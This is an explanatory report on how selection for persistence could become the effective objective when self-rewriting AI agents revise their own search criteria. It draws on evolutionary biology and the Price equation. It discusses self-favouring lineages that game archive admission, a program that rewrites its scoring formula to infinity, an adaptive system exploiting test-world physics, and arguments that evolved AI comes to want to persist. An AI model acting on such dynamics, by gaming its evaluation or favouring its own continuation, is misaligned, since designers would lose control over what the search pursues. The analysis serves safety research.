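# Differential persistence as the effective objective when AI agents can revise their own search criteria

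## Search criteria, archives and natural selection

Open-ended search is a family of artificial intelligence methods in which a program keeps producing new things, such as robot controllers, practice tasks or other programs, without a fixed goal. A rule selects which results are worth keeping, and the search builds its next results from those. More recently, researchers have applied the method to AI agents, programs built around a language model that can act by, for example, writing and running code. In these systems, agents produce new agents by rewriting their own code. If they could also rewrite the selection rule, it is not obvious what the search would tend towards. One proposed answer comes from evolutionary biology and is based on differential persistence, the tendency of some variants to last, or to leave lasting descendants, more than others because of their traits.

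### Fixed objectives, and why some researchers dropped them

The usual way to search is to write a formula that scores every candidate, then look for candidates with higher scores. Evolutionary computation does this with a population. The program scores each member, copies the best ones with small random changes, scores the copies and repeats the process. Practitioners call the formula a "fitness function", which can be confusing because biologists use "fitness" to mean the expected number of descendants a variant leaves. Keeping "fitness" for the biologists' quantity and calling the designers' formula an "objective" helps avoid this confusion. For a program, fitness can also include how much it continues to run.

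An objective can lead a search away from its goal. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) illustrates this with a woven finger trap. Pulling your fingers apart looks like progress but doesn't free them; you first have to push them together, which looks like getting more stuck. The paper calls such problems deceptive. A search that rewards only closeness to the goal will discard the stepping stones, the unpromising states that lead to a solution.

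Their remedy, novelty search, drops the objective and rewards candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones. The program compares each new candidate x with its k nearest neighbours in behaviour, μ₁ to μₖ, and takes the average distance:

ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

The neighbours come from the current population and from an archive, a permanent store of past candidates that were highly novel when they appeared. A high ρ means few others have behaved like x, so x gets to reproduce. If ρ also passes a set threshold, x enters the archive.

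Lehman and Stanley compared two kinds of search using simulated robots in mazes with dead ends close to the goal. One rewarded robots for finishing near the goal, and the other, novelty search, rewarded them for finishing where no robot had finished before. In the harder maze, novelty search found a solution in 39 of 40 runs. The objective-based search succeeded in 3 and a search that picked parents at random in 4, so the objective was no better than chance. When they removed two of the outer walls, novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs and the objective-based search in 2. The drop for novelty search fits their expectation that robots could wander into the empty space outside and count as new every time. The walls had helped guide the search, so the results of a search without an objective depend on more than its written criterion.

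*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) has since defined open-endedness formally, in terms of an observer who watches a sequence of artifacts and tries to predict later ones. The observer's error in predicting artifact T from what had appeared by time t is ℓ(t, T). The sequence is novel if, for any t and any later T, some artifact T′ beyond T is harder to predict, so that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. It is learnable if more history always improves prediction, so that E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)] whenever t < t′ < T. A system is open-ended if the sequence it produces is both novel and learnable. A television showing static isn't novel, because nothing new remains once the viewer has learned the statistics of the noise. If the television instead hops at random between unrelated kinds of noise, its output isn't learnable, because the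 viewer can't use past channels to predict the next one.

Interestingness enters this definition through ℓ, because the observer chooses which errors count and therefore which features of an artifact are worth learning about. Hughes and colleagues specify in a footnote that the observer must fix ℓ in advance, without knowledge of the system. Otherwise an observer could ignore the system's artifacts, invent others that it finds novel and learnable, and call the system open-ended. Unlike a human observer outside the system, a population of agents that judges its own output and rewrites its standards along the way cannot meet this requirement.

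### Two interestingness criteria

An interestingness criterion is the rule a search uses to decide which new results or agents are worth keeping and building on. Novelty search uses a simple one, distance from what came before. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) points out that such formulas tend to run into Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An agent rewarded for novelty, for example, may produce endless trivial variations.

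OMNI instead uses a language model to judge which tasks are interesting. The rationale is that such models have been trained on a vast amount of text about what interests or bores people. The system trains a game-playing agent on a pool of tasks. It first weights each task by learning progress, which is how much the agent's success rate has recently changed. It then gives the language model a list of the tasks the agent already does well and has it predict which of the others people would find interesting. The weight of any task the model labels boring is multiplied by 0.001, so the agent almost never trains on it.

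The main test used Crafter, a two-dimensional relative of the game Minecraft. Zhang and colleagues mixed 15 interesting tasks with 90 boring ones (collect two pieces of wood, collect three, and so on) and 1,023 that were far too hard. An agent that drew tasks at random learned 4 of them, one that used learning progress alone learned 55, and one that also used the language model's judgement learned 82, including 14 of the 15 interesting ones. The experimenters decided beforehand what counted as boring, so the result shows that the language model's judgements matched theirs and made training more efficient, but not that the model can recognise what is interesting in general.

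Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, object that what a person would want to learn next need not be what an artificial learner can make progress on. By their criterion, a thing is interesting to the extent that the learner can expect, with more computation, to find a shorter description of it together with everything the learner already knows. Let x be the thing and that existing knowledge encoded as one string of bits, and let Kʳ(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints x within r steps. As r grows, Kʳ(x) falls, and each drop is the discovery of a regularity that took more computation to find.

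A learner has to choose where to spend effort before it knows what the effort will bring, but most earlier measures of this family capture progress only after the fact. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore ask whether past drops predict future ones. Let t be how far the learner has looked and m the point of the last drop, both in bits, on a scale that stands in for computing time. Under two standard assumptions about which strings are likely to turn up, they prove that the chance of any further drop is roughly 2^−(t−m), up to a logarithmic correction in the exponent. After ten bits without progress, the chance is about one in a thousand. It depends heavily on how recent the last drop was and hardly at all on the size or number of earlier drops. Under a third assumption, which penalises long computations, the chance of further progress is about zero. The time scale in the proofs is physically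 unrealisable, but experiments on three simple kinds of universal computer showed the same trend.

This criterion's judgments change constantly because a string is no longer of interest once the learner has fully compressed it, but the rule that produces them stays the same. Revising a criterion means changing that rule, which is the case this report considers.

Agents have some reason to revise their search criteria, because nobody has a criterion that is clearly right. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, tested several criteria against the theorems that contributors to Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics, had listed as main results. Each criterion had to rank a listed theorem above an unlisted one from the same field. Ranking by the height of the tree of earlier results on which a theorem rests was correct for about 73% of pairs, ranking by a language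 model that saw only the statement for 76%, and ranking by a weighted mix of many features for 78%. Adding the language model's score to the mix raised this to 81%. No single measure was enough, and any of these criteria would somewhat misdirect an exploring agent.

### The loop of a population that rewrites itself

Systems whose agents rewrite themselves share a simple cycle. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) started from one coding agent and ran this cycle 80 times. The agents edited the code around their language model, such as their tools and their way of working through a problem, but the model itself never changed. A program around the agents, called the outer loop, ran, scored, stored and copied them.

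1. The outer loop picks a parent from the archive of past agents.
2. The parent studies records of its own test results, settles on an improvement and writes it into a copy of its code. The altered copy is the child.
3. The outer loop runs the child on a set of test tasks and records the score.
4. If the child runs and can still edit code, the outer loop adds it to the archive. If not, the outer loop discards it.
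5. The outer loop picks the next parent, and the cycle repeats.

A criterion can act at several points in this cycle. It can govern parent selection (which archived agents produce the next ones), guide what a parent chooses to change, define good performance through the test tasks, or determine what enters the archive. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), a successor to OMNI that invents its own training tasks, applies a criterion to archive admission. A language model compares each new task with the most similar ones in the archive and judges whether it is interestingly new. Novelty search uses the same score for admission and parent selection.

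Agents can rewrite a search criterion that is part of their own code, but they can change one in the outer loop only if the designers let them. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents could not change the archive rules or parent selection. Its successor, which Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe in *Hyperagents*, lets agents change the procedure for making children but keeps the evaluation fixed. Neither system therefore allows free revision, in which agents may change their criteria without the change having to pass any fixed test.

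### Natural selection among programs

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's scheme to three principles: individuals in a population differ (variation), those differences are associated with different rates of survival and reproduction (differential fitness), and offspring resemble their parents in the relevant respect (heredity). Any entities that meet these conditions, living or not, may evolve, whatever the mechanism of inheritance. Resources need not be scarce. If two bacterial strains have more broth than they can use, the one that divides faster will still come to predominate.

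Natural selection can act even on molecules. Lewontin describes experiments by Spiegelman and colleagues on strands of RNA that an enzyme copied in a test tube. With an inhibiting chemical present, one mutant strand doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute, so the mutant's advantage depended on the mixture.

*Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) refines the scheme in ways that matter for programs. The 1970 wording required fitness itself to be heritable, which is more than necessary. If tall parents have more children and height runs in families, height will increase in the next generation even if it brings no advantage after that. Variation doesn't have to be random either, although selection may explain less of the outcome when variation is already biased in a useful direction. Natural and artificial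 selection count as the same process, so selection by a designer's benchmark qualifies as much as selection by a drought.

A population of self-rewriting agents can meet all three conditions for natural selection. Edits make children differ from their parents, but each child starts as a copy of its parent's code and stays mostly like it. Parent selection gives some agents more children than others.

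Suppose each agent's code also contains a criterion for what counts as interesting. The criterion varies between agents, and a child inherits it unless the parent rewrites it. If some criteria cause the agents that carry them to leave more descendants, then the criterion is also under selection. This is an inference from Lewontin's conditions that neither Lewontin nor the builders of these systems draw.

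An example from Godfrey-Smith shows how little it takes. Every individual splits into two copies of itself, but type A does so every day and type B every second day, so A grows by a factor of 2 per day and B by a factor of √2. After ten days one A has become 1,024 and one B has become 32, and A makes up 97% of the population. If A and B were agents whose criteria happened to favour short and long projects, the first criterion would have taken over without any agent ranking speed as valuable. (The example assumes that agents copy themselves whenever they are ready, which an outer loop that doles out children one at a time would prevent.)

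The inference depends on how faithfully the criterion passes from parent to child. The resemblance can be loose, since Godfrey-Smith requires only that parent and offspring be more alike than randomly chosen members of different generations. But if every agent invented its criterion afresh, there would be nothing for selection to accumulate. An archive that only deletes some of its entries is also a doubtful case, because nothing reproduces. Differential persistence still covers this case, so it is the broader notion in that respect.

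*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) holds that open-ended systems have no fixed, explicit objective and that their values can evolve and emerge from the system's dynamics. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues more broadly that Darwinian selection favours AI that propagates itself. The claim examined here, which is narrower than either, is that when agents can freely revise their search criteria, whatever objective the designers or agents state stops governing the search. Differential persistence then becomes the effective objective, meaning that the process tends to increase whatever gets archived, copied and given computing time, whether or not anyone represents that as a goal.

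## The argument that persistence becomes the objective

The nearest thing to a published version of this claim concerns superintelligent machines, not open-ended search. Menezes (2016), in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, asks what happens once a machine can edit its own utility function, the formula that scores outcomes for it. Menezes concludes that within an evolutionary process the implicit utility function "is always reducible to persistence". The essay has nothing on archives or interestingness, so applying the idea to agents that revise their search criteria takes some extra steps. Written out, the argument goes like this:

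1. Criteria differ between agents, and children tend to inherit their parents' criteria.
2. An agent's criterion affects how much storage, copying and computing time the agent and its descendants get.
3. No fixed test ranks the criteria.
4. So criteria that help their carriers continue become common, whatever their authors meant them to reward.

The first two premises apply Lewontin's conditions for natural selection to criteria. Papale (2021) describes these conditions as the benchmark formulation of Darwinian evolution since 1970. The third premise follows from the definition of free revision. Combining the premises is an inference, and any of them can be false for a given system.

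### Whether the premises hold

The first premise is easy to doubt when every agent uses the same unchanging language model, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Suppose an agent's criterion is a line in its code telling the model to favour "interesting" work. Lineages can reword the line, but the same model interprets every version. The less the rewording changes what agents favour, the less variation selection has to act on.

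There is some evidence that an agent's goal affects whether its lineage continues. Parent agents in *Darwin Gödel Machine* usually diagnose their own failures before editing, but the system sometimes assigns them a goal written by its designers. One such goal is to stop running into the context limit, the maximum text a language model can take in at once. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) reports that 18% of attempts with this goal produced a working child that reached a proper evaluation, against 40% of other attempts. Yet the average change in test score was almost the same for edits with designer-written goals of any kind (0.34 points) and self-diagnosed edits (0.33 points). The evidence is indirect because children don't inherit these goals. Part of the gap in survival may also come from the parents, since only some were eligible for the context goal.

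The absence of a fixed test matters because of a distinction in Norman Packard's *Intrinsic Adaptation in a Simple Model for Evolution* (1989). Adaptation is extrinsic when a specified fitness function governs evolution, and intrinsic when evolution results from the system's own dynamics as its evolving parts interact. *Perpetuating evolutionary emergence*, by Channon and Damper, takes up the distinction and discusses a famous intrinsic example, Thomas Ray's Tierra, a virtual computer filled with programs that copied themselves and that nothing scored. Parasites appeared that had dropped almost half their code and ran a neighbour's copying routine instead. Some hosts became immune, and others made parasites copy the host. *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (2017) quotes Ray's complaint that organisms under artificial selection "are not free to invent their own fitness functions".

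Even Tierra's selection wasn't purely intrinsic, because the system deleted the oldest programs to free memory, with a bias against those that caused errors. Channon and Damper treat artificial selection as one part of a system. It can select only for what its designer specified, so anything else that emerges must come from the system's own dynamics. An interestingness criterion that agents can freely revise becomes part of those dynamics instead of something the designer specifies. *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them* (2018) argues more generally that a process can itself evolve if the system implements it through its own components, and that all existing artificial evolutionary systems hard-code at least some of their processes. The self-rewriting agents of 2025 and 2026 also keep some processes fixed, so the third premise describes a possible system better than it describes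 these agents.

### An edit that favours its own lineage

In a hypothetical archive of agents with no outside test, each agent is equally likely to produce the next child. The outer loop then picks an agent from the archive at random as the judge, which decides by its own criterion whether the child is interesting enough to keep. At first, every judge keeps half of the children it sees.

Suppose a parent, while writing its child's code, adds a line to the criterion so that a result counts as more interesting if it uses a certain planning tool. The parent may have good reasons for this, but only its own lineage uses the tool. Suppose also that agents with the new line keep every child from their own lineage and still keep half of the others.

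Let q be the lineage's share of the archive. With probability q, a child of the lineage gets a judge from its own lineage and is certain to enter. Otherwise its chance is one half. Its overall chance is therefore

q · 1 + (1 − q) · ½ = (1 + q)/2

while every other child's chance stays at ½. When the lineage has 1% of the archive, its children get in 50.5% of the time, so luck matters much more than the edit. When it has half the archive, they get in 75% of the time and make up 60% of new entries. The advantage grows with the lineage because every new member is also a potential judge.

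The tool need not be useful for this to happen. Nor does any agent have to cheat, since each can apply its criterion honestly and go on calling it interestingness. What matters is who judges. If parents judged their own children, the lineage would have its full advantage, 100% against 50%, from the start. If a fixed benchmark decided admission, the edit would help only if the tool also raised benchmark scores. (EURISKO, a program from around 1980 that revised its own rules of thumb, produced a rule that gained a high rating in a similar way.)

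An agent can also go too far and rate everything it already has as perfectly interesting, so that it stops working. Menezes illustrates this with a sliding puzzle of eight numbered tiles on a 3 × 3 grid. The program scores 100 minus the number of steps taken if the tiles are in order, and the negative of the number of steps if they aren't. From the example's starting position, two moves solve the puzzle, for a score of 98. But if the program can also edit its scoring formula as a move, it can replace the formula with a constant, infinity, which no solution can beat, and it never moves the tiles again. Menezes thinks that every sufficiently advanced designed intelligence ends up like this, and that only evolutionary pressure prevents it. In a population, an agent that stops working leaves no descendants, so the agents still producing children are the ones that avoided this edit.

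### Where the judging stops

The puzzle depends on an assumption about which formula is used to score the edit. Menezes' program compares the outcomes using the new formula. Under the old one, replacing the formula wastes a step and leaves the tiles out of order, for a score of −1, so the program would have no reason to do it. Any agent that revises its criterion has to judge the revision by some criterion, whether or not its programmers thought about which one.

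Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, calls the difficulty the evaluative lock. If a system uses its old criterion to approve a new one, the old one still governs the change. If it uses some other criterion, we have to ask where that one came from and what approved it. Koch answers that something has to stay fixed during any definite judgement, although it can be revised later. Criteria can therefore change without limit over time, but each change still has to be evaluated against something fixed at that point. Koch also finds no uncontroversial current example of an artificial system that revises its own evaluation criterion.

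Letting a program edit every part of itself leaves open which of the edited programs get to make further edits. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues put the part that solves tasks and the part that writes modifications into a single editable program, so the modifying part can rewrite itself too. Suwandi (2026), in *AI That Evolves Its Own Evolution*, asks "who reviews the reviewer?" and replies that there is no infinite regress because the program can edit itself at every level. That explains who makes the edits, but in *Hyperagents* a fixed outer loop selects which edited programs get to make more of them.

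Without a fixed test, agents can still judge one another indefinitely, but a judgement affects the search only if it leads to an event, such as a disk keeping a file, a program making a copy, or a scheduler giving a process computing time. These events take effect without anyone's approval, so the regress of judgements stops with them. A criterion influences the search for as long as its carriers run and no longer, whether or not anyone would defend it. The argument therefore ends with persistence rather than with some better criterion.

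People may judge these events, although nobody has to. An engineer who deletes a directory full of useless agents is applying a criterion, and so is a company that pays for computing time only while the agents find something worth having. In such cases agents persist partly because they satisfy people, and human judgement is part of the environment that selects them. The argument implies that human preferences have influence only through what people actually store, copy and pay for, not that agents will escape those preferences.

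Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, trace a similar chain in living things. Reinforcement learning trains a program by rewarding it, and takes the reward as given. Biological theories explain reward by the body's need to keep quantities such as its temperature within safe limits, and they attribute those limits to evolution. Hamidi and Deacon continue the chain into physics, ending with a system that holds itself together against the general tendency towards disorder. They go beyond evolution because it presupposes things that already maintain and copy themselves.

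Archived agents don't maintain themselves. Their files stay intact because people run the data centres that store them. If Hamidi and Deacon are right about where the chain ends in organisms, the comparison with software fails at the last link. A bacterium has to do the work of persisting, while an agent only has to avoid deletion and get computing time. Natural selection can still act on such agents, but their persistence depends on arrangements that people can change.

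### Three meanings of "objective"

An objective can be an outcome that an agent represents in its memory, code or internal workings and uses to guide its choices. It can be a quantity that a designer optimises, such as a benchmark score. It can also be a quantity that a process tends to increase, even if nobody represents it. The argument supports calling persistence an objective only in this last sense.

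*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) distinguishes selection for what a designer wants from natural selection by comparing a fitness function to horse breeding. Breeders choose which horses mate based on the traits they want, and researchers do the same when they write a formula for which programs should reproduce. Natural selection in a digital system has no such formula and no specific target, but some programs will still leave more copies than others.

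The agent's own goals can also differ from the quantity that selection increases. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) uses the psychologist Donald Campbell's idea of a vicarious selector, an inner criterion that stands in for natural selection. For example, an animal may spit out a poisonous berry because of its taste, before the poison can kill it. Taste is the inner criterion here, and the animal needs no concept of survival or expected descendants to use it. Similarly, the agents in the archive example favour results that use a planning tool, and their lineage grows even if that isn't their goal.

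Menezes argues that evolution has an implicit utility function and concludes that an evolved superintelligence's drive for persistence "will ultimately override any other concerns". This conclusion needs a further premise that the four-step argument doesn't supply. Selection for persistence produces an agent that *wants* to persist only if wanting to persist helps it survive better than having suitable tastes does. That may be true of very capable agents in unfamiliar situations, where old tastes no longer lead to survival.

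*Artificial Id* (2026) describes a small experiment in which an adaptive system could have learned to steer using its sensors, as its designer had in mind. Differential persistence instead selected a trick that exploited the physics of the test world, because the trick kept the system going longer. Selection depended on the consequences of behaviour in that world, which the designer's view of the problem did not affect. The paper presents this as a minimal case and extrapolates a long way from it, to persistent AI systems in general.

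### Is it a tautology?

Critics of Darwin have long complained that "the survival of the fittest" is empty if the fittest are just those that survive. One could likewise object that the conclusion about criteria means only that the criteria that persist are the ones that persist.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* entry, philosophers of biology mostly reply that fitness is a propensity, like fragility. A fragile glass may never break, and an organism likely to leave many offspring may, through bad luck, leave none. Calling one organism fitter than another is therefore a claim about what will probably happen rather than a report of what did.

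For agents in an archive, this propensity can be unusually easy to estimate before any children arrive. In the example above, the 75% follows from the admission rules and the lineage's share. If the rules are too complicated to calculate it this way, researchers could restart a population many times from the same saved archive, with different random numbers, and count the descendants. The estimate is testable because it might fail to predict the results of another set of restarts.

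Estimating what will persist, rather than waiting to see, can also produce surprising results. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models a lineage of AI agent copies that must choose between two objectives without knowing which one the environment will reward. In each generation, every copy that acted on the rewarded objective produces m new copies, and the others produce none. Suppose the environment rewards the first objective nine times out of ten. A single copy has the best chance of reproducing if it always chooses the first objective, but if every copy does so, the whole lineage dies out the first time the environment rewards the second. A lineage that splits its copies between the two objectives can survive.

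One difficulty with the propensity reply is that an average number of offspring isn't always enough to rank two variants. A variant that leaves two offspring every year and one that alternates between one and three have the same yearly average, but after two years the first has four descendants and the second has three. The philosopher Robert Brandon therefore added a correction to the definition of fitness, to be specified for each case. Pence and Ramsey later proposed a general definition based on long-run growth across all the possible lines of descent, but it works only under certain conditions, such as that the population doesn't fluctuate chaotically. These difficulties matter less for a particular archive with known rules, because one can choose the measure that fits those rules.

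Chance also makes it hard to estimate fitness from past counts. Suppose those counts put the fitness of two variants at a ratio of 7 to 3, but the two do equally well in the next generation. The estimate may have been wrong, or chance may have affected the new result. More counts of the same kind can't fully settle which, because chance may have distorted the earlier ones too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the solution is independent knowledge of how traits help their bearers. Some of this knowledge is easier to get for self-rewriting agents than for animals, because anyone with access can read the code that admits, copies and runs them, although it is harder to tell from the code how a criterion changes an agent's behaviour.

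Even with this reply, the last step of the argument follows almost automatically from the premises, at least in a large population over enough time. The Price equation, a standard formula for how selection changes the average of a trait, makes the connection exact. The empirical questions are whether the premises hold in a given system and which criteria help the agents that hold them.

### Selection has no goals

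The argument does not require evolution to have a purpose, and Hamidi and Deacon, like most biologists, hold that it has none. This answers another objection, that calling persistence an objective brings purpose back into the process. We can predict that a process will favor persistence without attributing a purpose to it, just as we can predict that water will run downhill.

A more serious version of the objection is that evolution doesn't maximise anything. Hamidi and Deacon quote the economist Herbert Simon, who thought that organisms adapt well enough to "satisfice" (to get by) but don't in general optimise. On this view, persistence is a threshold. An organism is either viable or not, and the many ways of being viable have no single ranking. Grass and grasshoppers both persist, and it makes little sense to ask which persists better.

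Whether this applies to a population of agents depends on the population's rules. Suppose an archive keeps every child that runs, never deletes anything and gives each entry the same computing time. Among agents that run, a criterion that helps its carriers then has little advantage over one that doesn't, so very different criteria can coexist as long as there is room. Once computing time is short and some entries get more of it than others, relative success matters, and it makes sense to speak of a quantity that the process tends to increase.

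"Persistence becomes the objective" is shorthand for a change in which criteria are common. It doesn't mean that agents last longer and longer. In the example, the self-favouring lineage has an advantage only while there are other lineages to displace. After it takes over, all its children enter the archive, but an average agent's share of the future archive is the same as it was at the beginning, because the shares always add up to one.

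### What is it that persists?

The claim that persistence becomes the objective is too vague to test unless one specifies what persists, because a file, an agent, a lineage and a criterion can persist separately. An agent that has made itself inert may stay in an archive forever as a file. A lineage can survive by replacing its criterion in every generation. A criterion can outlive the lineage where it began if other agents copy it into their own code.

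The philosopher Frédéric Bouchard addressed this problem in biology, where reproduction can be hard to count. A grove of aspens may be one plant with many trunks growing from shared roots, so it isn't clear whether a new trunk is an offspring or just growth. *Causal Processes, Fitness, and the Differential Persistence of Lineages* (Bouchard, 2008) proposes to assess fitness by how lineages persist, with clonal plants, colonial organisms and ecosystems as the motivating cases. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of his definition, the fitter of two lineages has the stronger propensity to last for a given period, Z. Leaving many offspring is only one way to raise that propensity.

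The definition is useful because it requires a stated period of time, Z. The self-favouring lineage might fill its archive with poor work within a week, and its operators might shut the project down after a month. It would be fitter than a lineage with a more demanding criterion over a week, but might not be over a year if the demanding lineage was running somewhere else. A claim that selection favours some criterion is therefore incomplete without a period of time, and two people who disagree about it may have different periods in mind.

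Bouchard's definition still concerns lineages. The biologist W. Ford Doolittle went further in 2014, when he tried to make Darwinian sense of Gaia, the hypothesis that life on Earth helps keep the planet habitable. There is only one biosphere and it has no offspring, so it can't have become stable by out-reproducing others. Doolittle argued that survival alone can partly explain its stability. If many biospheres change over time and some die out, those that remain will tend to have acquired features that help them last.

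*Alternative mechanisms for Gaia* (Nicholson, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2018) tested the idea in a simple model. It compared biospheres that could acquire persistence-enhancing features by chance with biospheres that survived or died by chance alone. Selection by survival was enough to raise the probability of survival. Environmental feedback could help or hinder persistence. The comparison also bears on the charge of tautology, because selection could have failed to beat the baseline of pure chance.

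*Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?* (Arthur and Wilkinson, 2026) distinguishes selection by survival from sequential selection, in which a single system repeatedly collapses and restarts until it reaches a state that lasts. Both have counterparts in software that don't involve reproduction. If a hundred long-running agents edited their criteria in place, those still running after a year would tend to have criteria compatible with continuing to run. A single agent whose operator restarts it with a different criterion after each crash would spend most of its time with criteria that don't lead to crashes.

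However, selection is weak without copying. The group can only shrink, and selection can pick only among the variants its members happen to reach. Copying lets a successful edit spread to many agents, any of which may add another. The elaborate results people associate with evolution mostly depend on this accumulation.

The most useful thing to count is the search criterion itself. Its fitness is how much the agents carrying it are expected to run after a stated time, whether they inherited it, copied it from other agents or kept it by surviving unchanged. A copy in an inert file adds nothing to its fitness, because that copy no longer directs any search.

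## The mathematics of selection among programs that design their successors

If a criterion's fitness is the expected running time of the programs that carry it, the standard way to track its spread is George Price's equation. The equation splits a change into the part caused by some variants leaving more copies and the part caused by copies differing from their originals. Programs that design their successors differ from living things mainly in the second part.

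### The Price equation

Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes the change in a trait's average value from one generation to the next as

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w · Δz)

Each parent has a trait value z and a fitness w, defined here as its contribution to the next generation relative to the average parent's. Δz is the average trait value of a parent's offspring minus the parent's own. The first term, the selection term, is the covariance of w and z, which is positive if parents with high z tend to leave more offspring. The second, the transmission term, is the average of Δz, weighted by w.

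To track how common a search criterion is, let z be 1 for an agent that holds it and 0 for one that doesn't, so z̄ is the share of agents holding it. The selection term is positive if holders leave more copies than other agents do. The transmission term is negative if holders often write children without the criterion, and positive if other agents often write children with it.

The equation follows from the definitions alone, so it can't be wrong, and some critics think this makes it empty. Gardner mentions that they compare it to a footballer who, when asked how the team will win, answers "by scoring more goals than the other team". He replies that a child learning the game needs exactly this information. The equation defines selection in general, but making predictions requires a model of what determines w and Δz.

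### A criterion that starts at 1%

Suppose 1% of a large population holds a criterion that favours its own carriers. Each carrier leaves 20% more copies than any other agent, and every copy keeps its parent's criterion. If other agents leave one copy each, the average is 0.01 × 1.2 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.002. The transmission term is zero, and the selection term is

0.01 × 0.99 × 0.2 / 1.002 ≈ 0.002

so the share rises by about 0.2 percentage points, to 1.2%. That looks negligible, but the ratio of carriers to other agents grows by a factor of 1.2 every generation. It starts at 1 to 99 and passes 1 to 1 in generation 26. Around that point the share rises by about 4.5 points per generation.

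Running the Price equation forward like this isn't always possible, because the next covariance may depend on details that the average leaves out. As *A stochastic version of the Price equation* explains, the method works with two types because the average then determines the whole distribution. The equation doesn't give the probability that a type takes over, which matters in a small archive. In an archive of 100 agents, a type with a 1% share has only one carrier. If the number of copies per carrier follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1.2, that carrier's lineage has about a 69% chance of dying out, despite its advantage.

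Now suppose that editing turns a fraction u of the carriers' copies back to the original criterion. While carriers are rare, their numbers relative to the rest are multiplied by 1.2 × (1 − u) each generation. This factor falls below 1 when u exceeds 1/6, so the criterion can't spread when it is rare, even though its carriers leave 20% more copies. If u is smaller, the criterion spreads but levels off at a share of 1 − 6u.

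| Generation | No copies revert | 1 in 10 reverts | 1 in 5 reverts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 5.9% | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| 20 | 28% | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| 40 | 94% | 14% | 0.2% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 39% | 0.02% |

A reversion rate of one in six would be extraordinarily high for a gene, but it is quite possible for a line of code that a language model reads and may rewrite every time it makes a child.

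### When the editing does the work

Biologists can usually ignore the transmission term. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* (Nettle, 2020) explains that the term averages out to about zero because DNA copying is faithful and mutations are random with respect to their function. But people who learn from each other change what they learn in consistent directions.

Nettle simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each new singer learning from five singers of the previous generation, and measured how unpredictable the songs were. In one run, singers of simple songs attracted more learners. In another, learners chose their teachers at random but forgot some of the surprising parts. In the third, singers of elaborate songs attracted more learners, but the learners simplified the songs by more than enough to cancel this out. Songs became steadily simpler in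 all three runs, and the curves looked almost identical, so it was impossible to tell from the trend whether selection had caused it, played no part, or worked against it.

The same problem applies to self-rewriting agents, perhaps more strongly, since a single language model may do all the writing. Suppose the model replaces other criteria with one particular criterion in 5% of the children it writes. If that criterion starts at a 1% share and brings no extra copies, it passes half in generation 14, well before the self-favouring criterion above. It would take over even if its carriers left 4% fewer copies than other agents. If they left 10% fewer, it would settle at a share of one half.

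These figures are inferred from the Price equation, but they show a gap in the argument that persistence becomes the effective objective. The model would write the criterion it favours even into a population where no agent held it, so differential persistence does not explain that criterion's spread. Before attributing a criterion's takeover of an archive to selection, an observer would need to compare parents' criteria with their children's, as well as count the children.

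### Fisher's theorem and the survival of the flattest

The biologist Ronald Fisher published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection in 1930. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives a version of it by making fitness itself the trait in the Price equation. Write f for a variant's fitness and ⟨f⟩ for the population average. If offspring are exact copies of their parents, the average changes each generation by

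Δ⟨f⟩ = Var(f) / ⟨f⟩

A variance is never negative, so average fitness can't fall. It rises until only the fittest of the original variants remain. In the example without reversion, it climbs from 1.002 towards 1.2.

The guarantee no longer holds once offspring differ from their parents. Most mutations in living things do harm, so selection pushes fitness up while mutation pulls it down, and the population settles where the two balance. The variant with the highest fitness need not win, because mutation may also damage it most.

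Biologists call this the survival of the flattest. Imagine fitness as the height of a landscape in which nearby points are similar genotypes. Offspring born on a tall, narrow peak soon fall off it, while those on a low, broad hill mostly land on ground nearly as high. For a smooth, bell-shaped peak, Harris derives the long-run growth factor

λ = f_max · (2 / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν)))^(d/2)

where f_max is the height of the peak, d is the number of dimensions in which genotypes can vary, and ν is the variance of mutations divided by the squared width of the peak. In two dimensions, a peak of height 2 that is only as wide as a typical mutation has a growth factor of 0.76. One of height 1 that is ten times as wide has a factor of 0.90. The second population comes to predominate with half the peak fitness.

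The first demonstration that robustness to mutation can outweigh fitness came from software. *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms* describes how Wilke and colleagues took self-copying programs with a common ancestor and let some adapt to a high mutation rate and others to a low one. The low-mutation group became fitter, but when the experimenters made the two groups compete at a raised mutation rate, the less fit but more robust programs from the high-mutation group won. Harris cites a later experiment, *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses*, as confirmation in viruses.

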